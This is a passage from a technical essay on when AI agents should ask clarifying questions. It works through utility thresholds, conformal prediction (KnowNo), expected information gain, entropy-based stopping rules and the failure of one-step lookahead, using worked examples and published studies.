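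Each option has one utility if the user wants the service and another if not. The values below are made up and use Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1.

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Create the appointment | 1 | 0.5 |

If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, doing nothing has an expected utility of 1 − p, asking has 0.9, and creating the appointment has 0.5 + 0.5p. On a graph these are three straight lines, and the best choice at each p is the one whose line is highest. Doing nothing is best below p = 0.1, asking is best from 0.1 to 0.8, and creating the appointment is best above 0.8. Once the system has computed the two crossing points, it only has to check which range p falls in.

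The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted appointment window is worse for a user who is deep in another task. If the window's utility drops from 0.5 to 0, the threshold for acting rises from 0.8 to 0.9. A user in a hurry loses more when the system fails to help, which lowers the threshold for acting. A large screen also lowers it, because an unwanted window is less likely to cover what the user is looking at.

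The middle region can disappear. Suppose the user finds questions so irritating that asking is worth only 0.6, whether or not they want an appointment. At p = 1/3, doing nothing and acting are both worth about 0.67, and at every other p one of them is worth more than that, so asking is never the best choice. The system should go straight from doing nothing to acting, even though it is most uncertain near the middle.

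### Conformal prediction

The thresholds above need values for L and c. A different kind of gate starts from a target success rate. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used a statistical method called conformal prediction to build one, named KnowNo, for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In one of their examples, a robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" and sees a plastic bowl and a metal one.

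1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each of the five a probability.
2. Before deployment, the researchers collect 400 example situations in which they know the right option, and record the probability the model gave to that option.
3. They set a cut-off that the right option cleared in enough of the examples. For a target of 85%, the basic version of the method requires 341 of the 400.
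4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose probability reaches the cut-off. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks for help.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.3. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.35, both stay in the set and the robot asks which one to use. If it gives them 0.8 and 0.15, only the plastic bowl stays and the robot goes ahead. When only two options have significant probability, this amounts to a confidence threshold of about 0.7. The cut-off comes from past examples and a target, so nobody has to put a number on how bad a mistake or a question would be.

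In return, the designer gets a guarantee that, with 99% probability over the choice of calibration examples, the robot will complete at least the target share of new tasks. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because the robot then asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was biased towards the options labelled D and E. It still met the 85% target in simulated kitchen tasks, but it asked for help in 86% of them, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM-2L.

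The guarantee is an average over tasks, so it doesn't cover each task or each type of task. A robot that succeeds in 95% of easy tasks and 45% of hard ones meets an 85% target if four tasks in five are easy. The guarantee also counts all failures equally. Putting the metal bowl in the microwave and moving the wrong coloured block each count as one failure, so the guarantee doesn't require the robot to be more careful about the microwave. A designer could calibrate dangerous tasks separately with a stricter target, but would still have to judge the stakes to choose that target.

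The guarantee also requires new tasks to come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, so a robot that moves to a different home may lose it. The person has to give the right answer when asked. The guarantee covers the choice of a step and assumes that the robot can carry it out. In the kitchen tests with a real robot, KnowNo chose correctly 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks.

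The method keeps the average number of options in the set as small as possible, provided the model's probabilities are accurate, but it doesn't directly minimise the number of questions, which Ren and colleagues leave to future work. In a multi-step task of sorting toy food, with a target of 75%, the robot asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. Its plans were right 76% of the time, compared with 41% when it never asked. Whether this large improvement justified so many questions depends on L and c, which the method leaves out.

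### When the user can repair a mistake

Many mistakes aren't final. If the user can repair one at a cost of r, and always notices it, then r takes the place of L. Acting first is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,r < c.$$

In the earlier example of a report that the user could redirect, p = 0.8, r = 3 and c = 1, so the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Since p is above the threshold, the agent was right to act and accept an average loss of 0.6. If repairing a mistake takes no more effort than answering a question, the threshold is zero or below, and the agent should never ask. A file that the user can restore with one click is a typical case. In experiments, REVOIR often found that asking had no advantage over acting and receiving a correction.

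If an action is irreversible, a mistake causes the full loss L. The agent can't undo emailing the salary data to the wrong Sam, so the threshold stays at 0.99. In a long task, a mistake may be easy to repair at first but get harder to repair as later steps build on it. Gulati and colleagues therefore model a late answer as less valuable when a larger share of the work already depends on the missing fact.

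A user can only repair a mistake they notice. Let d be the probability of noticing it. The average loss from acting is then

$$(1-p)\,[\,d\,r + (1-d)\,L\,].$$

For the routine report, with L = 10, the loss from acting first is 0.2 × (10 − 7d), which is below the cost of a question only if d is above about 0.71. The user also has to spend time checking each delivery. If a check costs 0.5 and a truthful answer would have made it unnecessary, the loss from acting first is at least 1.1, so the agent should ask.

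An agent can sometimes choose a version of an action that is easier to correct. It could save the email to Sam as a draft, so the user can fix it before anyone else sees it. Similarly, when LookOut couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and let the user pick the day. Under uncertainty, Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly, because that still moves the user closer to a solution and leaves little to undo.

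### What a question costs people

The cost of asking a question is the least certain number in these formulas. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that the costs used in reject rules are usually unknown in practice. REVOIR avoids this problem by letting the user set the cost.

Research on interruptions at work suggests that c varies from moment to moment. Gulati and colleagues cite Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) for the finding that task outcomes depend on when an interruption occurs, and Mark and colleagues (2008) for measurements of the cost of recovering from a badly timed one. The second study is called *The Cost of Interrupted Work: More Speed and Stress*, and counting only lost minutes would leave out the stress. Both studies are much older than language-model agents, and neither gives a value of c for a question like "Which Sam?"

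Horvitz's group also timed how long several LookOut users spent on a message before opening the scheduling service, and found that they spent longer on longer messages. LookOut used this pattern to decide how long to wait before offering help. If a user didn't respond to a question, LookOut apologised and withdrew it after a wait that depended on how likely the user was to want the service. This limits the disruption to a user who is too busy to answer.

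Search engines provide far more data, though it is harder to interpret. In *MIMICS*, Zamani, Quispe and colleagues (2020) released records of a panel that Bing showed above its search results, with a clarifying question and up to five possible answers. The records cover 414,362 different queries from September 2019 and include a panel only if Bing had shown it at least ten times. Only 71,188 of the panels, about 17%, received any clicks. Zamani and colleagues warn that they chose the queries for variety, so the figure doesn't represent Bing's overall click rate. It also doesn't show that the questions annoyed anyone. The results were on the same page, so a user could skip the question with almost no effort, whereas an agent that stops work until the user replies requires much more of them.

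*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises other studies of search, which found that good clarifying questions improve people's searches and poor ones hinder them. One found that questions increased trust in the system but could also demand more mental effort. Zamani and colleagues mention a study of voice search in which users liked being prompted for clarification. For some people, then, a good question may be almost no burden, or even welcome.

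Zheng and colleagues' own, more recent experiment involved 180 people. Each participant worked with an AI assistant on three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip to New York. For half of them, the assistant asked two clarifying questions before each recommendation. Two of the three recommendations broke a requirement given to the participant, such as a budget limit.

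People who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent less time reviewing the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision that a question had covered. Someone who has just told the assistant when they can view an apartment may assume it got the viewing time right.

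The questions therefore have a cost that c normally leaves out, because they make other mistakes harder to catch. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent has attached the wrong version of the report, and that the question "Which Sam?" lowers the user's chance of noticing this from 60% to 40%. With L = 10 and r = 3, the question adds 0.05 × 0.2 × 7 = 0.07 to the average loss, which is negligible. With L = 100, it adds 0.97, which nearly doubles the cost of asking.

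The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the questions, because the assistant also used the answers to tailor its recommendations, and more tailored advice could also make people less vigilant. The participants were paid to make decisions in invented scenarios, so they may have checked less carefully than they would with their own money.

A pilot for the same experiment gives a rough idea of d, the probability that a user notices a mistake. Only 6 of 21 people noticed a recommendation that broke a stated requirement, and one noticed a factual error. If users noticed a wrong delivery just as rarely, acting first on the routine report would lose 1.6 on average, so the agent should ask. A misdirected email may be easier to notice, because the wrong Sam might write back.

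Few studies observe the burden directly. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), which gives agents a budget for interruptions, two professional annotators compared the burden of pairs of simulated conversations, so they were judging interruptions that nobody had experienced. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* comes closer with a study in which people try to recreate an image by describing it to an assistant. They can answer up to 15 questions and stop whenever they like, so where they stop indicates when another answer is no longer worth the effort. They also receive a bonus for good results, so the stopping point depends on the size of the bonus as well as on their patience.

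A designer may not need an exact value for c. Suppose c could be anything from 0.2 to 3. For the routine report, the threshold could then be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.98, which is too wide to be much use. But at p = 0.8, the agent only needs to know whether c is less than 2. For the salary data, the same range of c puts the threshold between 0.97 and 0.998, so at p = 0.8 the agent should ask wherever c falls in that range. Uncertainty about c matters most for everyday requests with moderate stakes.

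LookOut avoided the problem in another way, by letting users set the thresholds themselves. Horvitz points out that any such setting implies a set of utilities. If a wrong delivery loses 10, a user who wants the agent to act on routine reports only when it is at least 95% sure is implicitly setting the cost of asking at 0.5. The designer could then use that cost to work out the user's threshold for other tasks, although people may choose a round number without considering what it implies.

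## Asking until uncertainty is low enough

A confidence threshold depends only on the probability of the best option, whereas an entropy gate depends on how spread out the agent's whole belief is. Calculating entropy doesn't require utilities, so a designer can use an entropy gate without deciding how bad a mistake is or how burdensome a question is.

### Expected information gain

The expected information gain (EIG) of a question is the entropy of the belief now minus the average entropy after the answer:

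$$EIG(q) = H(b) - \sum_{y} p(y \mid q)\, H(b_y).$$

Suppose the agent is 80% sure the report is for Sam Lee, and the user's reply names the right Sam 80% of the time. Before the reply, the entropy is 0.72 bits. The agent will hear "Lee" with probability 0.68, which would lower the entropy to 0.32 bits, or "Patel" with probability 0.32, which would leave the agent at 50/50 and raise the entropy to 1 bit. The average entropy after the reply is 0.68 × 0.32 + 0.32 × 1 = 0.54 bits, so the expected gain is 0.18 bits. An answer can increase the entropy, as "Patel" does here, but under Bayes' rule the expected gain is never negative.

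The agent can get the same number by looking at the answer, Y, instead of the intention:

$$EIG(q) = H(Y \mid q) - \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, H(Y \mid q, \theta).$$

H(Y | q) measures how unpredictable the answer is, and H(Y | q, θ) measures how unpredictable it is to someone who already knows the intention θ. In the example, the reply is "Lee" with probability 0.68 and "Patel" with probability 0.32, so H(Y | q) is 0.90 bits. Someone who knew which Sam the user meant still couldn't predict whether the user would slip. The chance of a slip is 20%, so H(Y | q, θ) is 0.72 bits. The difference is again 0.18 bits.

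The two forms are equal because you can write the entropy of the intention and the answer together as either of two sums. One is the entropy of the intention plus the uncertainty left about the answer once you know the intention. The other is the entropy of the answer plus the uncertainty left about the intention once you know the answer. Setting these sums equal and rearranging gives one form on each side of the equation.

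The form based on the answer is often easier to compute, since the agent doesn't have to update its belief for each possible reply. It also shows why a question with an unpredictable answer may reveal nothing about the user's intention. If the agent asks the user to toss a coin and report the result, the answer has an entropy of 1 bit, but knowing the intention wouldn't make it more predictable, so the gain is zero.

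For a yes/no question, let p be the probability that the true answer is "yes" and ε the chance that the reply is wrong. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2026), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, use the formula

$$EIG = H_2\big(\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p\big) - H_2(\varepsilon),$$

where H₂(x) is the entropy of a belief that gives one option probability x and the other 1 − x. "Is it for Lee?" with p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2 gives H₂(0.68) − H₂(0.2), the same 0.18 bits. Whatever the error rate, the gain is highest when p = 0.5, so that "yes" and "no" are equally likely.

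Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, prove a similar result for questions with more answers. If every possibility is equally likely and the user is truthful, the best question with a given number of answers divides the possibilities into equal groups. Suppose the report could be for any of sixteen colleagues. "Is it for Ana?" separates one colleague from the other fifteen and gains an expected 0.34 bits. "Does the surname start with a letter from A to M?" gains 1 bit if it separates eight from eight. A question that lists all sixteen names gains 4 bits, but the user has to read the whole list. Kobalczyk and colleagues therefore favour questions that have few possible answers and divide the possibilities evenly.

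### Two kinds of entropy gate

An entropy gate can test either the remaining entropy or the expected gain of the best available question.

With only two options, a threshold on remaining entropy is equivalent to a threshold on confidence. A 90/10 belief has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so "ask while entropy is above 0.47 bits" is the same rule as "ask while the best option's probability is below 0.90". The salary data's threshold of 0.99 corresponds to 0.08 bits.

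With more options, the two rules differ. Suppose one report is equally likely to be for Lee or Patel, an entropy of 1 bit. For another report, the agent gives Lee a probability of 0.8 and each of twenty other colleagues 0.01, an entropy of 1.59 bits. With a gate set at 1.2 bits, the agent asks about the second report but not the first. Without asking, it would send the first report to the wrong person half the time and the second a fifth of the time. If a wrong delivery loses 10, the agent accepts an average loss of 5 on the first report and asks a question to avoid an average loss of 2 on the second.

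An agent that keeps asking until entropy falls below a threshold can also get stuck in a loop. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 bits and the agent asks whether the cover should be blue or green. The user replies, "I don't know, you choose." The agent's belief about the user's preference is still 50/50, so the entropy is still 1 bit and the agent asks again. It will do so after every such reply, because the rule depends only on how much uncertainty remains, not on whether a question could reduce it. This pathological over-asking can happen whenever the user doesn't know the answer or the agent has run out of useful questions.

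An agent that asks only when the expected gain is high enough will stop in this situation, provided it has learned from the reply that the user can't answer. The expected gain of asking again is then zero, however high the entropy is. If the agent still assumes that the user will name the colour truthfully next time, it will calculate a gain of 1 bit and repeat the question.

### Where bits and value part

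Neither kind of gate depends on how the answer will be used. The table compares four questions from the running example, each costing 1 to ask.

| Question | Expected gain in bits | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Which cover colour? | 1 | 0.05 |
| Which Sam? (routine report, truthful answer) | 0.72 | 2 |
| Which Sam? (routine report, 80% reliable answer) | 0.18 | 0 |
| Which Sam? (salary data, agent 95% sure, truthful answer) | 0.29 | 5 |

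The question with the largest expected information gain is worth a twentieth of what it costs to ask, while the most valuable question, about the salary data, has a gain of only 0.29 bits. If the agent asks only when the expected gain is above a threshold, that threshold has to be below 0.29 bits for it to ask about the salary data, but then it also asks about the cover. Raising the threshold to 1 bit excludes the question about the cover, but also the one about the recipient. No threshold makes the agent ask exactly the two questions that are worth asking.

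The unreliable answer has a positive gain even though, as the earlier calculation showed, it can't improve the decision.

Subtracting the cost of the question doesn't solve the problem. Kobalczyk and colleagues define a question's utility as its expected gain minus a cost, so the cost must be expressed in bits. For the routine report, a truthful answer is worth 2 / 0.72, or about 2.8, per bit, so a cost of 1 is equivalent to 0.36 bits. For the salary data, an answer is worth about 17 per bit, so the same cost is only 0.06 bits, and for the cover it is 20 bits. The designer would need a different conversion for each question, and would have to calculate the value of information to find it, which using entropy was supposed to make unnecessary.

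### When entropy does measure value

There is one kind of decision for which the expected gain is exactly the value of information. Suppose the agent's final act is to report a probability for each possibility, and its utility is the logarithm (base 2) of the probability it gave to the truth. Under this logarithmic score, a report of 0.5 for the truth earns −1, and a report of 1 earns 0. The agent gets its highest expected score by reporting its actual belief, and that score is

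$$V(b) = \sum_{\theta} b(\theta) \log_2 b(\theta) = -H(b).$$

The value of information is the average V after the answer, minus the current V. Since V is negative entropy, this is the expected fall in entropy.

With the logarithmic score, the V in the earlier graph becomes a curve with no straight sections, so any answer that changes the agent's belief has some value. The 80% reliable reply is worth 0.18 to an agent that has to state probabilities, but nothing to one that has to send a report.

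The statistician Morris DeGroot explained in 1962 that every decision problem has its own measure of uncertainty, and that the value of information is the expected fall in that measure. For the routine report, the measure is the average loss from acting now, which is 2 when the agent is 80% sure and 5 when it is at 50/50. If the agent is 80% sure and gets the reply that is right 80% of the time, the loss becomes either about 0.6 or 5. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to 2, so the expected fall is zero. Entropy is the right measure for the logarithmic score, and an appendix to *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents* also connects the two.

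Few agents finish a task by reporting probabilities, but entropy can still rank questions correctly. If each matter has two options, all mistakes are equally bad and all answers are truthful, then the matter with the highest entropy is the one where guessing has the highest expected loss. The agent still needs something other than entropy to decide when to stop asking.

Choosing questions by their expected reduction in entropy can even work better than a value-of-information calculation that assumes the agent must act straight after the answer. With sixteen equally likely colleagues, "Is it for Ana?" and the question about the surname both raise the chance of choosing correctly from 1/16 to 2/16, so one-step lookahead gives them the same value. But the surname question has an expected gain of 1 bit, compared with 0.34 bits for the question about Ana, because it leaves less uncertainty for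 later questions to resolve. If the agent can ask four questions, halving the list each time will identify the colleague for certain, whereas asking about four names in turn gives it only a 5/16 chance of choosing correctly.

### Systems that stopped at a set entropy

*Open-domain clarification question generation without question examples* (White, Poesia and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that played a version of Twenty Questions, guessing which of several photographs a person had in mind. An image-captioning model described each photograph, and the program turned phrases from the descriptions into yes/no questions, such as "Is there a motorcycle?" It asked the question with the highest expected gain, updated its belief by Bayes' rule, and repeated this until the entropy of that belief fell below 1.0 or it had asked 20 questions.

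Each question's expected gain depended on the information the program already had. In one example, "Is there a motorcycle?" had an expected gain of 0.46. Once the program had the description "food", that gain dropped to 0.26, while the gain of "Is there a plate?" rose from 0.43 to 0.84.

White and colleagues recruited 40 people to play ten games each. With ten photographs and no initial description, the program's success rate rose from 10%, which is chance, to 75.5% after an average of 6.4 questions. With 25 photographs and an initial description from the player, it rose from 58.5% to 75.0% after an average of 7.2 questions. When the entropy level was lowered, the program asked more questions and guessed correctly more often.

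The level of 1.0 doesn't correspond to any particular success rate. If it is in bits, as the study's other entropies appear to be, a program that stops there could have two equally likely photographs left, and so a 50% chance of being right. It could also have about an 86% chance, if one photograph is that likely and the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other nine. A designer who wanted the program to be right three times in four would have to find a suitable level by trial. The program was also kept from looping, because it could ask at most 20 questions and discarded each one after asking it.

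Testoni and Fernández (2024), in *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, varied the entropy level that triggered a question and measured what the extra questions achieved. They used written dialogues in which one player describes a clip-art scene and the other tries to recreate it. Their program played the second role. Whenever its entropy over an object's size (small, medium or large) exceeded the set level, it asked a question such as "What size is the tree?", covering up to two objects. A template supplied the correct answer.

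The table gives the results for about 1,000 test dialogues. The average number of questions includes dialogues in which the program asked none.

| Entropy level | Questions per dialogue | Sizes correct | Percentage points gained per additional question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 76.9% | – |
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 82.4% | 5.2 |
| 0.7 | 2.28 | 86.0% | 2.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.51 | 87.3% | 1.1 |

Each reduction in the level adds a little over one question per dialogue, and each added question improves accuracy less than the ones before it. A level of 0.3 gives the highest accuracy. But if answering a question is as bad for the user as losing two percentage points of accuracy, 0.7 is the best of the three levels, because the extra questions asked at 0.3 add less than two points each on average. The best level therefore depends on how much questions burden the user, which entropy doesn't measure.

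The study also offers evidence that the program's own entropy is a better guide to when it needs help than human players' choices are. When Testoni and Fernández had the program ask about size at the points where human players had asked, its accuracy was only 77.3%. When a separate model trained on human players' decisions chose the moments, accuracy was 80.1%, about the same as when the program asked as many questions at random. Human players don't ask consistently, and they aren't unsure about the same things as the program.

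Entropy worked well here partly because the task suited it. Every question was about size, there were only three options, and the answers were always correct, so the program didn't have to weigh one kind of doubt against another. Size also had little effect on the overall result. The best version chose the right size about ten percentage points more often than the version that never asked, but the score for how closely the drawing matched the original rose only from 3.31 to 3.40 out of 5.

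### Choosing questions by information gain

More recent methods often use the expected gain to choose a question and a different rule to decide when to stop. *INFOGATHERER* (2026), for example, describes an agent for medical and legal problems that picks the question that should most reduce a version of entropy designed for vague or conflicting evidence. The agent stops when the probability of the best hypothesis reaches a confidence threshold. If it runs out of turns first, it declines to answer.

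Kobalczyk and colleagues leave open when to stop and concentrate on choosing the question. Their method has a language model do the following at each turn:

1. Propose a set of possible solutions that fit everything the user has said so far.
2. Propose several candidate questions.
3. Work out how each question would be answered if each solution were the right one.
4. Ask the question whose answers have the highest entropy, which for yes/no questions means the one that divides the solutions most evenly.

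One test of this method used a guessing game with 20 possible animals and five candidate questions at each turn. After ten questions, the model ranked its top guesses and received a score from 0 to 10 based on how high the right animal came. GPT-3.5 scored 6.2 with this method and 4.9 when it asked the first question it generated.

That score of 6.2 came from treating all the proposed animals as equally likely. When the researchers weighted the animals by the model's own probabilities, the score fell to 4.1, lower than the model scored without any calculation. They attribute this to bias in the model's probabilities, which favour some answers regardless of what the user has in mind. A gate that calculates entropy from such probabilities could stop asking too early because the model is confident in a wrong answer.

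In a second experiment, the possible solutions were computer programs, and each question was whether a proposed test case was correct. The simulated user answered by running the right program, so its answers were always correct. After four questions on one benchmark, 85.6% of GPT-3.5's programs passed the hidden tests, compared with 70.8% when it asked without calculating the gain. For GPT-4o-mini, a more capable model, the figures were 81.5% and 79.6%. Better models may already choose good questions without an explicit calculation.

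Choosing questions by expected gain can make them repetitive. *CLARINET* (Chi, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studied people trying to find a book they only vaguely remembered. When a few books had most of the probability, this method favoured questions that would tell those few apart, so successive questions could become very similar. Such questions achieve little if the right book is not among the few. In tests with a simulated user, a model trained to ask questions that moved the right book up the list found it 17% more often, in relative terms, than methods that chose questions by information measures.

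Grand and colleagues tested whether more informative questions lead to better actions, using a cooperative version of the board game Battleship. A "Captain" fires at squares on an 8 × 8 grid to sink hidden ships. Before any shot, the Captain can ask a yes/no question of a partner who sees the whole board. Each game allows up to 15 questions and 40 shots. The researchers assumed that 10% of answers would be wrong, so no question could have an expected information gain above 1 − H₂(0.1) = 0.53 bits.

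Weaker language models often asked uninformative questions when they had no help choosing them. For Llama-4-Scout, 18.5% of questions had an expected gain of zero, meaning that the answer could not add any information. When a program chose the question with the highest expected gain from a set of candidates, this share fell to 0.2% and the average gain rose. But with Llama-4-Scout or GPT-4o as Captain, the game score improved by only 0.02 to 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards hits and penalises missed ships and wasted shots.

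Grand and colleagues suggest that these models couldn't use the information to shoot accurately, much like the agent that asks "Which Sam?" and then carries out its original plan. When a program also chose the shots and decided when to ask, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76 and GPT-4o's from 0.45 to 0.78.

The program asks a question only if 0.95 times the average chance that its best shot after the answer will hit a ship is higher than the chance for its best shot now. If the best shot now has a 50% chance, the question has to raise the average to more than 52.6%. This is a strict-improvement rule with a margin, and it uses hits as the utility, not entropy. The program picks which question to consider by its expected gain, then uses the value of information to decide whether to ask it.

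The rule also spread Llama-4-Scout's questions over the game. Without it, the model tended to use all 15 at the start. Human players and GPT-5 used only about eight questions per game and saved some for later. GPT-5 did not benefit significantly from having a program choose its questions or its shots, which again suggests that these calculations help weaker models most.

Another way to account for value is to weight a question's expected gain by how much the answer matters. *SAILOR* (Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández, 2026) does this for optimization problems that people describe in words, such as finding the cheapest production plan. If the user leaves out a number, such as the cost of overtime, SAILOR provisionally guesses it, then varies the guess and solves the problem again to see how much the result changes. This gives each missing number an importance score s between 0 and 1. A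 question's score is its expected fall in entropy multiplied by 0.5 + 0.5s.

This formula puts the questions about the report for Sam in the right order. If the recipient has an importance of 1 and the colour has an importance of 0.025, the ratio of their values, the question about the recipient scores 0.72 × 1 = 0.72 and the one about the colour scores 1 × 0.51 = 0.51. The colour hardly matters, but its question keeps about half its score because the multiplier can't fall below 0.5. SAILOR uses importance only to rank questions, never to rule one out. After learning the recipient, an agent using this formula would still ask about the colour if its stopping rule allowed it.

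SAILOR stops when its total entropy falls below a set level, when five rounds in a row bring no progress, or after 30 questions. The limit on rounds without progress protects it from the loop that can occur when remaining entropy alone determines whether to keep asking. The entropy level is hard to interpret because the missing values are continuous. Their entropy can be negative and depends on the unit of measurement, so recording a weight in grams instead of kilograms raises it without adding any uncertainty.

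Sadeghi and colleagues tested SAILOR on 1,723 problems from which they had removed important numbers. A simulated user always gave the exact missing value. Across the seven sets of problems, SAILOR reached the correct optimal value in 27% to 88% of cases, compared with 6% to 34% when it kept its initial guesses. It asked an average of 1.4 to 5.7 questions. Part of the improvement may come from the language model revising its remaining guesses after an answer.

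The importance scores made almost no difference. Averaged over the seven sets, SAILOR was right 66.4% of the time with them and 66.1% without them, so the researchers switched them off by default in the released software. But this is weak evidence against weighting by importance. The researchers chose which numbers to remove by how much each affected the solution, so there were few trivial questions for the scores to rank low. The system could also ask far more questions than it usually needed, and the order of the questions matters little if the agent will ask nearly all of them. A fairer test would hide trivial numbers along with important ones and allow only a few questions.

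## Questions that are useful only together

An agent that follows a strict-improvement rule with one-step lookahead can ask too few questions, even when its probabilities and utilities are exactly right. It evaluates each question as if no others would follow, but some answers have no value without another answer.

### Two facts that have to match

Suppose the user asks the agent to arrange for Sam Lee and Sam Patel to go over the report together on Thursday. Each will be in either the London or the Leeds office that day. If they are in the same office, the agent should book the meeting at Lee's desk. Otherwise, it should set up a video call. The right arrangement is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, and each question the agent asks subtracts 1. The user knows where both will be and answers truthfully. The agent thinks each Sam is equally likely to be in either office, independently of the other.

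The chance that the two offices match is 50%, so acting now is worth 5. If the agent asks about Lee and hears "London", Patel is still equally likely to be in London or Leeds, so the chance of a match stays at 50% and the best arrangement is still worth 5. The same is true if the answer is "Leeds", or if the agent asks about Patel instead.

| | Expected utility before costs | Cost of asking | Expected utility after costs |
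|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Ask about one Sam | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Ask about both | 10 | 2 | 8 |

Each question alone has a value of information of 0 and a net value of −1, so the agent acts without asking. Together, the two questions are worth 5 and have a net value of 3. If the agent already had one answer, the other question would be worth 5 and the agent would ask it, but it never asks the first question. Removing the penalty for asking wouldn't help, because each question's net value would then be exactly zero, and the agent acts when there is a tie.

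The problem also arises when the odds aren't exactly 50/50. If the agent thinks Lee will be in London with probability 0.55, learning where Patel will be lets it choose correctly 55% of the time. That answer is worth 0.5, which is less than the cost of asking. At 0.7, the answer about Patel is worth 2, so the agent asks for it and then asks about Lee. With Patel at 50/50, the rule fails whenever Lee's probability is between 0.4 and 0.6.

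"Will they be in the same office?" is worth 5 and costs only 1, so an agent that thinks of this question avoids the problem, provided somebody can answer it. If the agent must ask Lee and Patel, and each knows only their own plans, it needs both answers.

Whether an entropy gate helps depends on what the belief covers. Suppose the gate lets the agent ask a question only if the expected information gain is above 0.5 bits. A belief about the two locations has four equally likely combinations, or 2 bits of entropy, and each answer removes 1 bit, so the agent asks both questions. A belief about whether the locations match has 1 bit of entropy both before and after one answer, so the expected gain is zero and the agent acts without asking.

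Tracking every underlying fact can be wasteful, however. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) shows this with an example that carries over to the report. Suppose the report could be for any of sixteen colleagues, and the agent only has to choose between the full version and a redacted one that only Ana should get. "Is it for Ana?" settles the choice. But if the agent tracks the probability of each of the sixteen names, "Is it for Ben?" has the same expected information gain. An agent that happens to leave Ana until last will ask about eight questions on average.

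### Narrowing down a long list

The same failure can occur in an ordinary search through a list of names. One example is the earlier case of sixteen equally likely colleagues, where each yes/no question halves the list.

| Colleagues left | Expected utility of acting now | Value of the next question |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | – |

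Four questions would raise the expected utility from 0.625 to 10, at a total cost of 4. But with one-step lookahead, the first question is worth less than its cost of 1, so the agent picks a colleague at random. If it had started with only eight names, it would have asked every question it needed, so the rule prevents the agent from asking when it is more uncertain.

### When one answer makes another redundant

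Questions can also overlap, in which case they are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. In the original request, the agent is 80% sure that the report is for Lee. If Lee works in sales and Patel in finance, "Which Sam?" and "Which department?" are each worth 2, with a net value of 1. Either answer identifies the right Sam, so the pair is also worth only 2. An agent that puts every worthwhile question into a single message would ask both and expect a net gain of 2, but the actual net gain would be zero.

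An agent that asks one question at a time and recalculates after each answer doesn't make this mistake, because the value of "Which department?" drops to zero once it knows which Sam the user means. One-step lookahead therefore handles redundant questions well but complementary ones badly.

The information in two answers can also overlap. In *Leveraged Learning*, Chernowitz (2026) describes a learner who must answer two yes/no questions and already knows that the answers differ. Each question has an entropy of 1 bit, for a sum of 2 bits, but one answer settles both. A single task can contain both complementary and redundant facts. In a ride-planning problem from *From Questions to Decisions*, not knowing a limit on journey times has a regret of 0 on its own but 0.141 once the other facts are known. For a vehicle's return time, the regret falls from 0.353 to 0.007.

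### Why a little information can be worth nothing

Economists have studied the general form of the problem since Radner and Stiglitz (1984) showed that, under certain conditions, a small amount of information has no marginal value. Chade and Schlee (2000) explain in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* that if the first small amount adds nothing and the information is useful at all, its returns must increase over some range, because free information never has negative value.

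Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains the result by noting that, with a limited number of actions, each one is best over a whole region of beliefs. Information that can't move the agent out of its current region is worthless, as with the 80% reliable reply about the recipient.

Two questions can be worth asking together even when neither is worth asking alone. Suppose the agent is 80% sure the salary data should go to Lee, and a wrong delivery loses 100. It can ask two people in the user's team, who are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently. One reply alone is worth nothing, because even "Patel" would only bring the agent to 50/50. But if the agent gets that reply, which happens 32% of the time, asking the other person would reduce its average loss from 50 to 20. Planning to ask the second person only if the first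 says "Patel" therefore reduces the average loss by 0.32 × 30 = 9.6, while asking the questions adds 1.32 on average. With one-step lookahead, the agent sends the salary data without asking either of them.

Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, analyse the related problem of finding the best of several alternatives with a limited number of measurements. The returns from measuring each alternative may increase at first but diminish after enough measurements, so the value curve is roughly S-shaped. When there are many identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some of them than to spread the measurements evenly. Similarly, if an agent has two salary reports to send and can ask only two questions, one reply about each report is worth nothing, but two replies about the same report are worth 9.6.

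Whitmeyer argues that all this depends on how information is measured. If the measure is the expected fall in entropy, and the agent gets the most useful information of each amount, then even a tiny amount has value and returns never increase. This is because a small amount of information can be a small chance of a complete answer. For the routine report, a user who tells the truth 10% of the time and otherwise replies "I'm not sure" provides only 0.07 bits on average, but the question is worth 0.2, whereas the 80% reliable reply provides 0.18 bits and is worth nothing.

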